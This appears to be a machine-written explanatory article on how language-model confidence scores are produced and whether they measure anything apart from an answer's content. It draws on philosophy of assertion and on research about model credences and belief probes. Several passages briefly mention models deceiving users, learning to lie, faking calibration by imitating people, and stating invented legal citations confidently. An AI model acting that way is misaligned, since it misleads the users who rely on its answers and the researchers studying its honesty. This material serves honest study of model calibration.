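# Measuring a language model's confidence separately from what it asserts

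## How a language model produces an answer and a confidence score

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Along with an answer, a user or researcher can get a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Some researchers compute the score from probabilities the model calculates while producing the answer. Others ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. It is also unclear whether any of them measures a degree of confidence distinct from the answer's content, meaning what the answer claims, however it is worded.

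### From text to probabilities

Suppose a user asks a model when a certain bridge opened. A program called the tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it, so by the last layer the final token's numbers depend on the whole question. These intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. Researchers search them for information about an answer's reliability that the answer itself does not show.

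From the activations at the last position the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, that token's logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unadjusted distribution. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it out. In the bridge example, four tokens have a real chance of starting the answer, and the others have logits so low that their probabilities round to zero.

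| First token of the answer | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 1.61 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| "It" | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| "1931" | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| "1928" | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The software that runs the model then picks a token. It can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling, or always take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Each new distribution is therefore conditional on everything that comes before it, including the words the model has just produced. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion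 in LLM Evaluation*, set out:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose each year is a single token, an answer that starts with a year ends there, and an answer that starts with "It" always continues with "opened in 1932". The probability of "It opened in 1932" is then 0.20 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 0.20. The distribution over complete answers is "1932" with 0.50, "It opened in 1932" with 0.20, "1931" with 0.20 and "1928" with 0.10. The token "1932" has a probability of 0.50 at the start of the answer and 1 after "It opened in". A researcher who reports "the token probability of 1932" therefore has to specify the token's position in the text.

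### Base models, post-training and the chat template

Developers first train a base model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This training pushes the model's token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If seven in ten similar passages continue with "1932", the model makes the smallest error by giving "1932" a probability of 0.7. A base model's probabilities therefore reflect what people write, whether or not it is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". The claim is false, but each token can have a high probability because every word fits the words before it.

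A base model continues a question with whatever plausibly follows it, which might be another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and then often on human judgements of which responses are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that this later stage encourages the model to put its probability on the answers people prefer, whereas the original training in next-token prediction matched how often each answer occurs. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on question-answering tests. Tuning raised the models' confidence every time, while accuracy changed little. So the 0.50 for "1932" depends partly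 on how the developer trained the model, and the base version might well give another figure.

Post-training also teaches the model a format for conversation. The model still receives one continuous run of tokens, so a chat template adds markers to show who is speaking. *DUET* (2026) reproduces the template for Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models. This template puts a marker and the word "user" before the question and a closing marker after it, then adds another marker and the word "assistant", after which the model begins its answer. Llama 3.2, from Meta, uses different markers for the same purpose. Templates also differ in where they allow system messages, which are standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, Qwen 3's template places a system message wherever it occurs in the conversation,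 whereas Qwen 3.5's accepts one only at the start.

Researchers can run a post-trained model without its template by giving it plain text to continue. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with six open models to separate the effect of post-training from that of the template. The template hardly affected accuracy in the smaller of their two Llama 3.1 models, which got 62.8% of multiple-choice questions right as a base model, 68.8% after post-training but without the template, and 69.1% with it.

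The markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's are only text, so anyone who controls the full input can put words in the assistant's turn that the model never produced. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's, and asked six models each time how likely it was to be correct. All six gave the answer higher confidence, on average, when it was in the assistant's turn.

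### Three numbers for one assertion

In the bridge example, the model has answered "1932". The user asks how sure it is, and the model replies "95%". Three numbers could now count as the model's confidence that the bridge opened in 1932.

The string "1932" has a probability of 0.50. This number is available as soon as the model answers, without a further question or any interpretation. But it is the probability of a particular wording. If the developer had trained the model to answer in full sentences, most of the probability would have moved from "1932" to "It opened in 1932", leaving the bare year close to zero, even though the model would be asserting the same thing about the bridge.

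The meaning that the bridge opened in 1932 has a probability of 0.70, the sum of 0.50 and 0.20. If someone sampled a hundred answers and grouped them by year, about seventy would be in the 1932 group. A person or a program has to decide which strings mean the same thing, which is easy for a year and much harder for a paragraph. It is unclear, for example, whether "in the early 1930s" belongs in the 1932 group. The probability also depends on the temperature. At T = 0.5, the same logits give the meaning a probability of about 0.85, but it seems odd to say that the model became surer about the bridge because someone changed a sampler setting.

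The model's stated confidence is 0.95. Of the three scores, only this one is presented as the chance that the answer is correct, and it does not depend on whether the answer was a bare year or a sentence. But the model produced "95%" the same way it produced "1932", by computing logits over the vocabulary and passing them through the softmax, now with the question, answer and follow-up question as context. The reply "95%" therefore has its own token probability, and sampling again might produce "90%".

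So one assertion has three different scores because each measures something different. The 0.50 is how often the model would produce this exact text, the 0.70 is how often it would give this year in any wording, and the 0.95 is what it outputs when a user asks how sure it is. None of them is "confidence" by default. Finding out when the bridge opened would not settle which score deserves the name, since all three are compatible with either a true or a false answer. A researcher needs many questions to check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.70, for example, are right about 70% of the time. Even perfect calibration would not show what kind of state in the model, if any, the score describes.

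### Why people want the number

People ask for a confidence score to help them decide whether to rely on an answer or check it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model has low confidence in its wrong answers, its users can check those and rely on the rest. The other model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its users have to check every answer or accept that one in ten is wrong. This difference matters considerably in law, where models have invented court decisions and cited them without any sign of doubt.

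Software can also act on a confidence score. Many systems now run a model as an agent, which takes actions in several steps with little or no supervision. Such a system could go ahead, ask the user or stop, depending on the score. If the score is below some threshold, a chat assistant could decline to answer or search the web first.

The sensible response depends on where the uncertainty comes from, which a score of 0.70 alone does not indicate. If the model was trained on few texts about the bridge, a search may well settle the date. If the town has two bridges and the user did not say which one, the question is ambiguous, and a search turns up two correct dates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for missing knowledge and abstention for ambiguity.

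### How the stated number became the common one

In 2022, two groups of researchers had language models assess their own answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a percentage or a word such as "medium". They argued that the model's token probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to phrase a claim more than uncertainty about the claim itself. Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models propose an answer and then judge it, and used as the score P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the proposed answer is correct. They remarked that a model usually has no explicit way of telling its own tokens from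 somebody else's. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked the chat models ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number, without training them to do so. They did this partly because many widely used models did not provide token probabilities, which the team had to estimate by sampling ten answers to each question.

The companies that sell the leading models have since narrowed access to token probabilities. The programming interfaces through which developers use these models may or may not return the logarithms of those probabilities ("logprobs"). In July 2025 Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* showed developers how to obtain logprobs for each chosen token and for up to 20 alternatives. J_Kvt later asked about their absence in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, and was told that the 3.X models no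 longer return them and that this was intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the request for logprobs as ignored and the response field as always empty.

Many recent models generate working text, called reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* allows logprobs only when reasoning is switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has the same rule, so developers cannot get logprobs from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which have no setting without reasoning. Logprobs for an answer that follows reasoning would be hard to interpret anyway. If the reasoning ends in "so the bridge opened in 1932", the token "1932" in the answer is likely to have a probability near 1, however many other years the reasoning considered.

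Models with downloadable weights allow every kind of measurement, so most experiments on token probabilities and activations use them. With a closed model, a developer can still send the same question many times and compare the answers, though this means generating each answer. People using a chat window rarely do that. They see "1932" and, after asking, "95%", but they cannot see the 0.50 or the 0.70.

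## What it means to separate confidence from content

In the bridge example, the model gives its answer, "1932", separately from its confidence, "95%". Ordinary speech often combines the two, as in "The bridge probably opened in 1932". Separating them requires deciding which part of the sentence expresses confidence and which expresses content. Philosophers of language have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century.

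### Force and content

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of an assertion, which is what it claims, from its force, which is the act of putting that content forward as true. The same content can occur without the force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", where the speaker says the words "it is raining" without asserting them. Likewise, the question "Did the bridge open in 1932?" contains the content of the model's answer without asserting it.

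Frege separated the content of a sentence from its assertion, but he allowed no degrees of assertive force. In the notation he published in 1879, a vertical stroke in front of a content marks it as asserted, and the stroke is either there or not. *The Kantian Background of Frege's Notion of Judgement* (van der Schaar, 2024) explains how Frege fitted "necessary" and "possible" into this scheme. Someone who calls a sentence necessary asserts it and also hints that it follows from general laws. Someone who calls it possible suspends judgement and indicates that they know of no laws that would rule it out. Neither word changes the content or the strength of an assertion.

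More recent philosophers do allow a speaker to commit more or less strongly. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both sentences present the same content, but the speaker of the second takes less responsibility for it. Benton and van Elswyk argue that hedges reduce responsibility by conveying that the speaker does not know. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, while "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd. They suggest that commitment rises and falls with the strength of the epistemic position the speaker claims, but they give no measure of how much.

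*Degrees of Assertability* argues that assertions can be more or less appropriate. If a doctor already has good reason to doubt a diagnosis, asserting it would be wrong, and it would be worse if lab results also counted against it. So even someone who agrees with Frege that assertion is all or nothing can accept that the support behind an assertion comes in degrees. When a language model answers only "1932", readers can't tell how much support the answer has.

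### Claims about probability

"It will probably rain" could assert that rain is likely or weakly assert that it will rain. Benton and van Elswyk use the surrounding conversation to tell these readings apart. Their example is "Jane probably left the party". As a reply to "Who probably left the party?", it makes a claim about probability, and someone who disagrees will say that Jane's leaving is very unlikely. As a reply to "Who left the party?", it makes a claim about Jane, and someone who disagrees will say that only Jack left. Likewise, "It will probably rain" is a claim about probability after "How likely is rain?" and a hedged forecast after "Will it rain?"

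Whether an answer is graded as correct can depend on how the grader reads the word "probably". Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, the model replies "It probably opened in 1932", and the true year is 1931. If the reply is a hedged answer, its content is that the bridge opened in 1932, and "probably" expresses the model's confidence. The reply is then wrong, though less badly wrong than an unhedged "1932". If the reply is a claim about probability, it may be right, because 1932 may have been the most likely year given the available evidence. The first reading fits better because the user asked for a date.

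Not everyone would divide the sentence this way. "Probably", "might" and "must" are epistemic modals, words for what is likely, possible or certain given some body of information. Cariani, in *Assertion and Modality*, asks whether they threaten the traditional view that every assertion has a proposition as its content. Philosophers often represent a sentence's meaning as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, instead uses sets of probability measures, each of which assigns a probability to every possibility. On this approach, the meaning of "The bridge probably opened in 1932" is roughly the set of measures that make 1932 more likely than not, so the degree of confidence is part of the meaning whatever the user asked.

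Moss also argues that "probably" does not report the speaker's state of mind. If Eric says that his son Liem is almost certainly likely to be wearing green, someone who has just seen Liem in red can call that false without disputing Eric's evidence. By the same reasoning, "The bridge probably opened in 1932" is about the bridge, while "I am 95% confident that the bridge opened in 1932" is about the speaker. A model's stated confidence is therefore a claim about the model, and it could be false even if the bridge did open in 1932.

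In the claim "The chance of heads is 50%", the 50% describes the coin and is part of the content. Someone who has examined the coin and tossed it thousands of times might be 99% confident in that claim. If the same person has to call the next toss, they can say "heads" with only 50% confidence. A program that records the first percentage in an answer as the confidence would therefore mistake the 50% in the claim about the coin for the person's confidence in it.

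Two people can agree on a probability but differ in how firmly they hold it. In another of Moss's examples, Eric has noted the color of Liem's shirt on 800 days, and it was green on 500. Madeleine has noted it on 8 days, and it was green on 5. Both give a probability of 0.625 that Liem is wearing green today. Eric can say that this is "definitely likely", while Madeleine should say something weaker, such as "might be probable". If both go by the share of green days, one more green shirt raises Madeleine's probability to 0.667 and leaves Eric's at about 0.625. A confidence score likewise does not show how much evidence lies behind it or how easily a new fact would change it.

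### How models use "must" and "might"

Language models often produce epistemic modals such as "may" and "has to", but a model might choose the wrong one for the evidence. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this with 150 short stories. In one, a toy is in a red, a green or a blue box. The toy "has to" be in the blue box if the story rules out both red and green, but only "may" be there if the story rules out just red.

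Eight open models chose between the two wordings. The four smaller ones, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were right in 51% to 72% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The four larger ones, with 70 or 72 billion, were right in 80% to 95%. Models did better when "has to" was correct than when "may" was. The weakest, Qwen2-7B, had an overall accuracy of 51% but got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time, which means it nearly always chose the same wording whatever the evidence. Adults in an earlier study with hidden-object stories scored 97% to 100%.

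In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) adapted these stories for Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, and gave it three ways to express uncertainty. When the evidence left the answer open, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it completed a sentence in its own words, 27% if it could reply "I don't know", and 80% if it gave a score from 1 to 5, with only 5 counting as certain. They traced the uncertain wording to a small set of features (patterns in the model's activations) and concluded that the model produces certain wording unless these features are active enough. Strengthening the top 20 features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences, but only 1 of 241 wrongly certain scores.

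The 80% may overstate the problem because, as with the coin, the confidence score could refer to two different things. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a stamp was in the yellow case, and the model gave its score without answering first. A score of 5 could mean that the model was certain the stamp was there, or that it was fully confident in the correct reply, which is that the stamp might be there. The results for words and for "I don't know" don't have this ambiguity, and they still show some overconfidence.

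### Vague answers and long answers

A speaker with limited evidence can hedge or make a weaker claim. A claim is at least as probable as any claim that implies it. In the bridge example, the model's samples give 1932 with a probability of 0.70, 1931 with 0.20 and 1928 with 0.10. If these are also the probabilities that each year is right, "the 1930s" has a 0.90 chance of being right, and "the twentieth century" is certain.

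The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners use this trade. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A asks where John spends the summer and B replies "Somewhere in Canada". B has given less information than A wanted, so A, assuming that B is being cooperative, infers that B lacks the evidence to be more exact. B has conveyed uncertainty without hedging or asserting anything about what B knows.

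A model that answers "the 1930s" with a confidence of 0.90 does not necessarily contain more information about the date than one that answers "1932" with 0.70, since both answers could come from the same probabilities. Training a model to give decades instead of years could raise its accuracy and average confidence without adding any information about bridges. Comparisons between models are only fair when their answers are about equally specific.

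Long answers raise a different problem because they contain many claims. Suppose the model writes that the bridge opened in 1932, names its designer, and gives its length and cost, with confidences of 0.70, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 respectively. On average, 79% of such claims will be right. The chance that all four are right is only 0.36 if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60 if they are not. A single score for the paragraph could reasonably be 0.79 or 0.36, depending on whether it rates the average claim or the paragraph as a whole. Readers need a separate score for each claim to see that the cost is the one most in need of checking.

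### Four meanings of "independent of the content"

Someone who calls a confidence score independent of an answer's content can mean four different things:

1. The model expresses the degree apart from the claim.
2. A researcher measures the degree by some route other than the asserted text.
3. The degree stays the same when somebody rewords the claim or attributes it to someone else.
4. The degree does not depend on which answer it rates.

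The first three are desirable and the fourth is a defect.

The reply "1932. Confidence: 95%" states the model's confidence separately from its claim, so a reader can accept the date and still doubt the number. "Probably 1932" leaves the reader to guess how confident the model is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) reports a study in which native speakers of seven languages marked the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases conveyed. For English phrases, the range was 0.23 wide on average. Japanese speakers read phrases of high certainty as weaker than speakers of the other six languages did. A stated number removes this guesswork but may still be a bad estimate. In the same study's multiple-choice tests, stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the four signals compared, behind token probabilities, repeated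 answers and hedges.

Measuring confidence separately is useful because a model can write the same text however uncertain the answer is. A model that gives 1932 in 99 of 100 samples and one that gives it in 40 might both write "It opened in 1932". Token probabilities or repeated samples would distinguish them. A stated confidence such as "95%" is less clearly separate, since it is more text from the same model, although it is not part of the original answer.

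Rewording an answer should not change the measured confidence in it. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" make the same claim about the bridge, so they are equally likely to be correct, even though a model assigns the two strings different probabilities.

Attribution is more complicated, since a source can be evidence. If the user adds that the date comes from the city archive, confidence should rise, because the archive probably has it right. The requirement applies only where the change of source gives no information about whether the answer is correct. The models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested gave the same answer a higher score in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Users sometimes guess, which could justify a small difference, but a model's own answers can be guesses too.

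A score that does not depend on the answer would stay at 0.95 whether the model was rating "1932", "1931" or "1928". Those scores cannot all be right, because the bridge opened in at most one of those years and the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) calls this defect answer-independence, and its experiments suggest that the confidence stated by two open models is close to answer-independent. Of the four properties, only this one is strictly independence from content. The others are independence from the sentence, from the asserted text, and from the wording and source.

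### Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer

A score that ignores the answer may still contain information about the question. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses "uncertainty" for how widely a model's possible answers to a question are spread, and "confidence" for the rating of one particular answer. Seo and colleagues write the distinction as P(·|q) and P(·|q,a), where q is the question and a is the answer. P(·|q) is a distribution that depends only on the question, such as the probabilities of all the possible answers. P(·|q,a) also depends on the answer, and here it gives the probabilities that the answer is correct and that it is incorrect.

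*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that much of the field uses "uncertainty" and "lack of confidence" interchangeably, so readers have to check which quantity each paper measures.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(q) = −Σₐ p(a | q) log₂ p(a | q)

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability, and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. It is 1.16 bits for the three years in the bridge example. If a researcher counts "1932" and "It opened in 1932" as different answers, the entropy rises to 1.76 bits, so measured uncertainty can depend on wording, as a string's probability does.

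The question has one entropy, but each answer has its own confidence. If the model's probabilities again match the chances of being right, a single sampled answer is correct with probability 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10², or 0.54. A method could give every answer to this question a score of 0.54.

| Answer | Uncertainty about the question | Confidence in the answer | Same score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
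| 1932 | 1.16 bits | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 1931 | 1.16 bits | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 1928 | 1.16 bits | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Over many questions like this one, the constant score would be perfectly calibrated, since 54% of the sampled answers would be right. But a user who got "1928" would see the same 0.54 as a user who got "1932". Uncertainty about the question might be enough to decide whether to search the web before answering, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given needs a confidence score for that answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found in question-answering tests that confidence in a particular response predicted whether it was correct more reliably than uncertainty about the question did.

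The probability that a model produces an answer is also not always the chance that the answer is correct. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are acceptable. A model that gives each year with probability 0.50 has an uncertainty of 1 bit, even though both answers are correct. The rule that the answers' chances of being correct cannot add up to more than 1 holds only when the answers exclude one another, as they do for the bridge.

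### Three criteria for a confidence score

A score that measures confidence in what an answer claims should meet three criteria, whichever method produces it.

A confidence score should not depend on how an answer is worded or who gives it. A researcher can test this by paraphrasing the answer, or by moving it from the assistant's turn to the user's, and checking whether the score changes. The paraphrase must keep the exact content, so "the 1930s" does not count as a paraphrase of "1932".

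The confidence score should depend on the content of the claim. If the researcher replaces "1932" with "1928", the score should change unless the model has equal evidence for both years. The scores should also be logically consistent. "The 1930s" should score at least as high as "1932", and the scores for "It opened in 1932" and "It did not open in 1932" should add up to 1.

A confidence score should help predict whether an answer is correct. A program could assign each distinct claim a fixed random number, which would stay the same when the claim was paraphrased and change when the content changed, but wouldn't help anyone decide what to check. Researchers therefore need to test the score on questions with known answers, to see whether answers with higher scores are right more often. Calibration alone is not enough, because the constant score of 0.54 is calibrated but cannot rank a right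 answer above a wrong one.

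## Whether a language model has a degree of confidence to measure

A score could meet all three criteria even if the model had no confidence to measure. A weather service's computer may give a well-calibrated 70% chance of rain, but few people would say that the computer is fairly confident it will rain. When we say this of a person, we attribute a credence to them, a mental state that is a degree of confidence in a proposition.

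Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about models' credences, or degrees of confidence. The first is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. The second is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. The third is that even if models have them, the attributions may be generally false, because the methods used to make them may not track credences.

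### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Statements like "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" look like descriptions of the model, and researchers support them with measurements. Keeling and Street therefore read them literally unless another reading fits better. They reject the reading that the statement is shorthand for how likely some token is to come next, because the statement is about who directed a film. They also reject the reading that researchers can merely get a useful number out of the model, whatever the number reflects, because many of these researchers say they want honest models. Lin, Hilton and Evans, for example, warned that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person, and that this would be compatible with a kind of dishonesty. The warning makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to misreport.

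This argument works only if there are no other readings. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a fictionalist reading, in which people talk as if models had beliefs because it is convenient. An engineer who says that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold could support that with measurements too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use "degrees of belief" inferred from some of a model's answers to predict others, but acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The semantic claim is therefore convincing for research on honesty, but less so where the score only helps people decide which answers to check.

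### Whether models have credences

Mentalists hold that a credence is a real psychological state that, together with a person's desires, causes their actions. Behaviourists hold that it is a number an observer works out from someone's choices, which need not correspond to anything inside the person. Keeling and Street think that researchers who measure credences in language models mean the mentalist kind, because they rely more on reports and repeated answers than on choices and hope to learn how the model works inside. Attributing that kind of credence to a model assumes that a computer could have the same kind of state as a brain, which is true if a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays rather than what it is made of. Anyone who rejects that assumption will deny that models have such credences, whatever the experiments show.

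Keeling and Street set aside a model's statement that it is 75% confident, because training on human text could produce such statements whether or not the model has credences (degrees of confidence). They look instead for abilities that credences would explain. For example, models can navigate a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Credences about the environment might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

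Probes provide more direct evidence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, and some probes distinguish true sentences from false ones better than chance. Keeling and Street reply that the activations might reflect something other than belief, such as desires that happen to correlate with the truth. This explanation is weak because tracking facts helps a model predict text, and it is hard to see why training would produce desires that match the facts. Their stronger reply is that a model could mark sentences as true or false without attaching a degree of confidence to either label.

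*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes an experiment in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from an artificial process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Transformers can therefore represent degrees of probability, but the experiment does not show that a chat model assigns one to a claim such as "The bridge opened in 1932".

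Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the objection that models only predict text by arguing that representing the world may be a good way to predict it. They cite Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. But Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs, because beliefs also have to guide action in a stable way, and a small change in the prompt can change what a model does. They consider the response that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case Claude would have no single degree of confidence about the bridge.

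Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that base models do not generally have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A base model's internal states function correctly if they help predict text, even when the text is false. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of these states' purpose, though they acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

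### What confidence could consist in

Researchers can't say whether a method measures confidence wrongly until they say what it is supposed to measure.

Confidence could be a property of the output distribution. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim as its probability of agreeing when asked, divided by its probability of either agreeing or disagreeing. A researcher would mismeasure this credence by counting "Yes" but not "Sure", or by adding an instruction that changes the distribution. The definition treats replies as sincere, so Hofweber and colleagues do not apply it to models that have learned to lie.

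A model's degree of confidence could instead be an internal representation, in which case both the token probabilities and the confidence the model states might misrepresent it. A probe would measure it wrongly if the probe picked up information the model never uses, or something that only correlates with confidence, such as how often a topic occurs in the training text.

On a third view, confidence is a disposition to act, for instance to answer a question, decline it or accept a bet. A researcher who measures confidence this way can mistake the model's goals for its confidence. A model instructed to be cautious might decline to answer even when its confidence is 0.90. A single decision is therefore weak evidence of the model's confidence, and the researcher has to vary the stakes.

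Finally, a model may have no degree of confidence beyond what it reports. It would then make no sense to ask whether an answer of "95%" matches the model's internal uncertainty. The model's reports could still be badly calibrated, and a researcher could still mistake an unusual reply for a typical one.

### Whether the usual methods would detect a credence

Keeling and Street object to relying on stated confidence because the software draws each reply at random, so even a model with a definite credence would report it correctly only by chance. This shows that a single report is imprecise, but it can still be informative. Keeling and Street themselves allow that many reports clustered around 95% could indicate a credence near 0.95.

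How often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly depends on the temperature and on top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. In the bridge example, "1932" has a probability of 0.50 as the first token, so with p at 0.4 every sample would be "1932". Keeling and Street suggest avoiding such distortions by setting the temperature to 1, the usual value in training, and p to 1, which leaves every token available. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. A model with a credence of 0.70 in 1932 might give that year 70% of the time, as a defender of the method could argue, or it might give its best guess every time, as people often do.

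A language model assigns probabilities to words, but a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, so researchers need a rule for converting word probabilities into credences. Suppose a user asks "Did the bridge open in 1932?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.15, and irrelevant tokens a total of 0.10. Keeling and Street reject all three of the conversion rules they consider.

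| Rule | Calculation | Credence | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Yes" only | 0.50 | "Sure" also affirms the claim |
| Additive | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 | Irrelevant tokens lower the result |
| Normalised | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) | 0.80 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim |

It is hard to include "Probably" in the measurement because the word has a token probability of 0.15 and also expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. The result can also change if the user instead asks, "Is it true that the bridge opened in 1932?"

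Hofweber and colleagues adopt the normalised rule and leave hedges out so that they can test whether a model's hedges match its credence. Hedges that helped determine the credence would partly match it by definition. That is a good reason, but the rule gives odd results for a model that nearly always hedges. If "Probably" has a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01, the credence is again 0.80, even though "Yes" and "No" together have a probability of only 0.05. They also always ask "Is it the case that p?", and do not explain why this wording should count for more than another.

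Keeling and Street show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that the methods fail. People used thermometers long before they had a good theory of temperature, and could check one thermometer against another. The same approach could work for measuring confidence if the methods agree where they should.

### Standards for a belief representation

Economists can use payments to encourage people to report their confidence honestly. Suppose someone reports a credence of x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A person whose credence is 0.70 expects 79 cents from reporting 0.70 and about 73 cents from reporting 0.95. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the model for a representation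 that meets four standards, each of which is a matter of degree.

A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about things the model should know. For credences, this means high values for truths and low values for falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims the model could not know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, for which a sensible credence would be about 0.5.

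A probe can be accurate without reading a model's beliefs, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2025), the same two philosophers reject arguments that models cannot have beliefs, but found that two well-known methods of reading beliefs from activations fail to generalise. One method used probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably learned some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. This is strong evidence against those probes, but it leaves open whether the models have beliefs that a better probe could find.

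Coherence means that credences obey the rules of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a claim. Researchers can test it without knowing the right answers. But "most Westerners believe this" may be nearly as coherent as "this is true", so coherence alone cannot identify a belief either.

Uniformity means the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. For degrees of confidence, a reading of 0.70 should mean the same for a claim about bridges as for one about arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negated statements.

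The use standard requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by editing the activations. An edit that lowers the model's confidence in "1932" should make the model more likely to hedge, decline to answer or give another year, and a larger edit should have a larger effect. This standard is the hardest to apply because the right effect depends on what the model is trying to do. Even a model trying to deceive its user would rely on accurate beliefs.

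### When a claim and its negation do not add up to 1

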